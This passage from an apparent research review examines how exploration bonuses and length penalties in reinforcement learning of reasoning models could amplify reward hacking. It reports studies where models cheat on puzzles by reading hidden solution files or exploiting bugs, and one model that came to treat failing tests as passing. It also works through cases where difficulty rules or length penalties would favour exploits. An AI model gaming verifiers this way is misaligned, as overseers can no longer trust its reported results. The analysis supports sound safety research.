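|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 43.9 | 51.1 | 64.0 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 46.0 | 55.4 | 66.0 | 76.0 |

These averages over four mathematics benchmarks are much higher than ordinary GRPO's, but with one attempt they are only 1.0 and 0.4 points higher than the best rival method's.

*Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) combines a similar rule with a length penalty. One version of the method gives five times the usual entropy weight to problems on which the model's past accuracy is below average. It also penalises correct answers that are longer than the shortest correct answer so far, but only while the model is doing better on that problem than it has in the past. For a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, this cut the average response on AIME 2024 from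 10,382 to 6,824 tokens and raised accuracy from 50.6 to 53.8 per cent. On AIME 2025, accuracy fell slightly, from 36.7 to 36.3 per cent, but the share of problems solved within 16 attempts rose from 63.3 to 70 per cent. A length penalty alone left that share unchanged on AIME 2025 and lowered it on AIME 2024.

### Where exploration and temptation meet

Exploration helps most on hard problems, but models are also more likely to cheat on them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models on three puzzles, including Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi, at five levels of difficulty. The models could cheat by reading a hidden solution file or using a planted bug. For most models and puzzles, cheating rose steadily with difficulty. In a separate test of ten consecutive Wordle games, models often played several games before finding the hidden solution,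 but once they had used it, they almost always used it again.

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for a cause of reward hacking in models' activations. They used everyday stories that contained no hacking to extract an activation pattern that strengthens as failures accumulate. On difficult or impossible coding tasks, the pattern grew stronger over the turns before a hack. Moderately weakening it reduced cheating in Qwen3.6-27B, but weakening it further made the model treat failing tests as passing. In GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern distinguished hacking from honest solutions but not from honest failures, so it may partly reflect task difficulty.

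These experiments used fully trained models, but the same tendency during training would compound the effect on advantages. In the earlier example, the hard problem reinforced the exploit about three times as strongly as the easy one did. If difficulty also made the model three times as likely to try the exploit, the hard problem would reinforce it about ten times as strongly.

Difficulty-aware rules direct exploration to problems the model struggles to solve. Zhang and colleagues got their best average, 55.8 per cent, when they gave a bonus only to problems with no passing rollouts. If the model produces an exploit on such a problem once in 100 attempts and an honest solution once in 1,000, the exploit will come first 91 per cent of the time. A bonus that doubles both probabilities helps the model find one or the other sooner, but the exploit is still just as likely to come first.

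The rule could then stop the search too early, because it judges difficulty by the verifier's pass rate. If four of sixteen rollouts pass through exploits and the rest fail, the pass rate is 25 per cent. That is above ρ = 0.2, so AER would treat the problem as easy and withdraw the bonus before the model had found an honest solution.

The length penalty of Luo and colleagues could also favour an exploit. Suppose an accepted exploit takes 50 tokens and an honest solution takes 500. With the coefficient of 0.1 that they tested, the penalty on the honest solution would be 0.1 × (500 − 50)/50 = 0.9, so it would earn 0.1 while the exploit would earn 1.

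All three teams trained on mathematics problems with answer checks and measured accuracy, but none tested its method in an environment with a known exploit. Çağatan and Zhao's gridworld experiments included exploits, but their entropy bonus applied everywhere, and they concluded that standard exploration fixes alone may not prevent such failures.

A developer could reduce the risk by checking accepted responses on the problems that receive the bonus, and by counting only confirmed solutions when measuring difficulty. Li, Wang and colleagues found audits most useful in groups with few accepted responses, which are largely the groups that AER selects. Wong and colleagues' public LeetCode environment has versions with the loophole open and closed. Running AER in both, with and without audits, would show whether the extra exploration leads to more solutions or just to earlier exploits.
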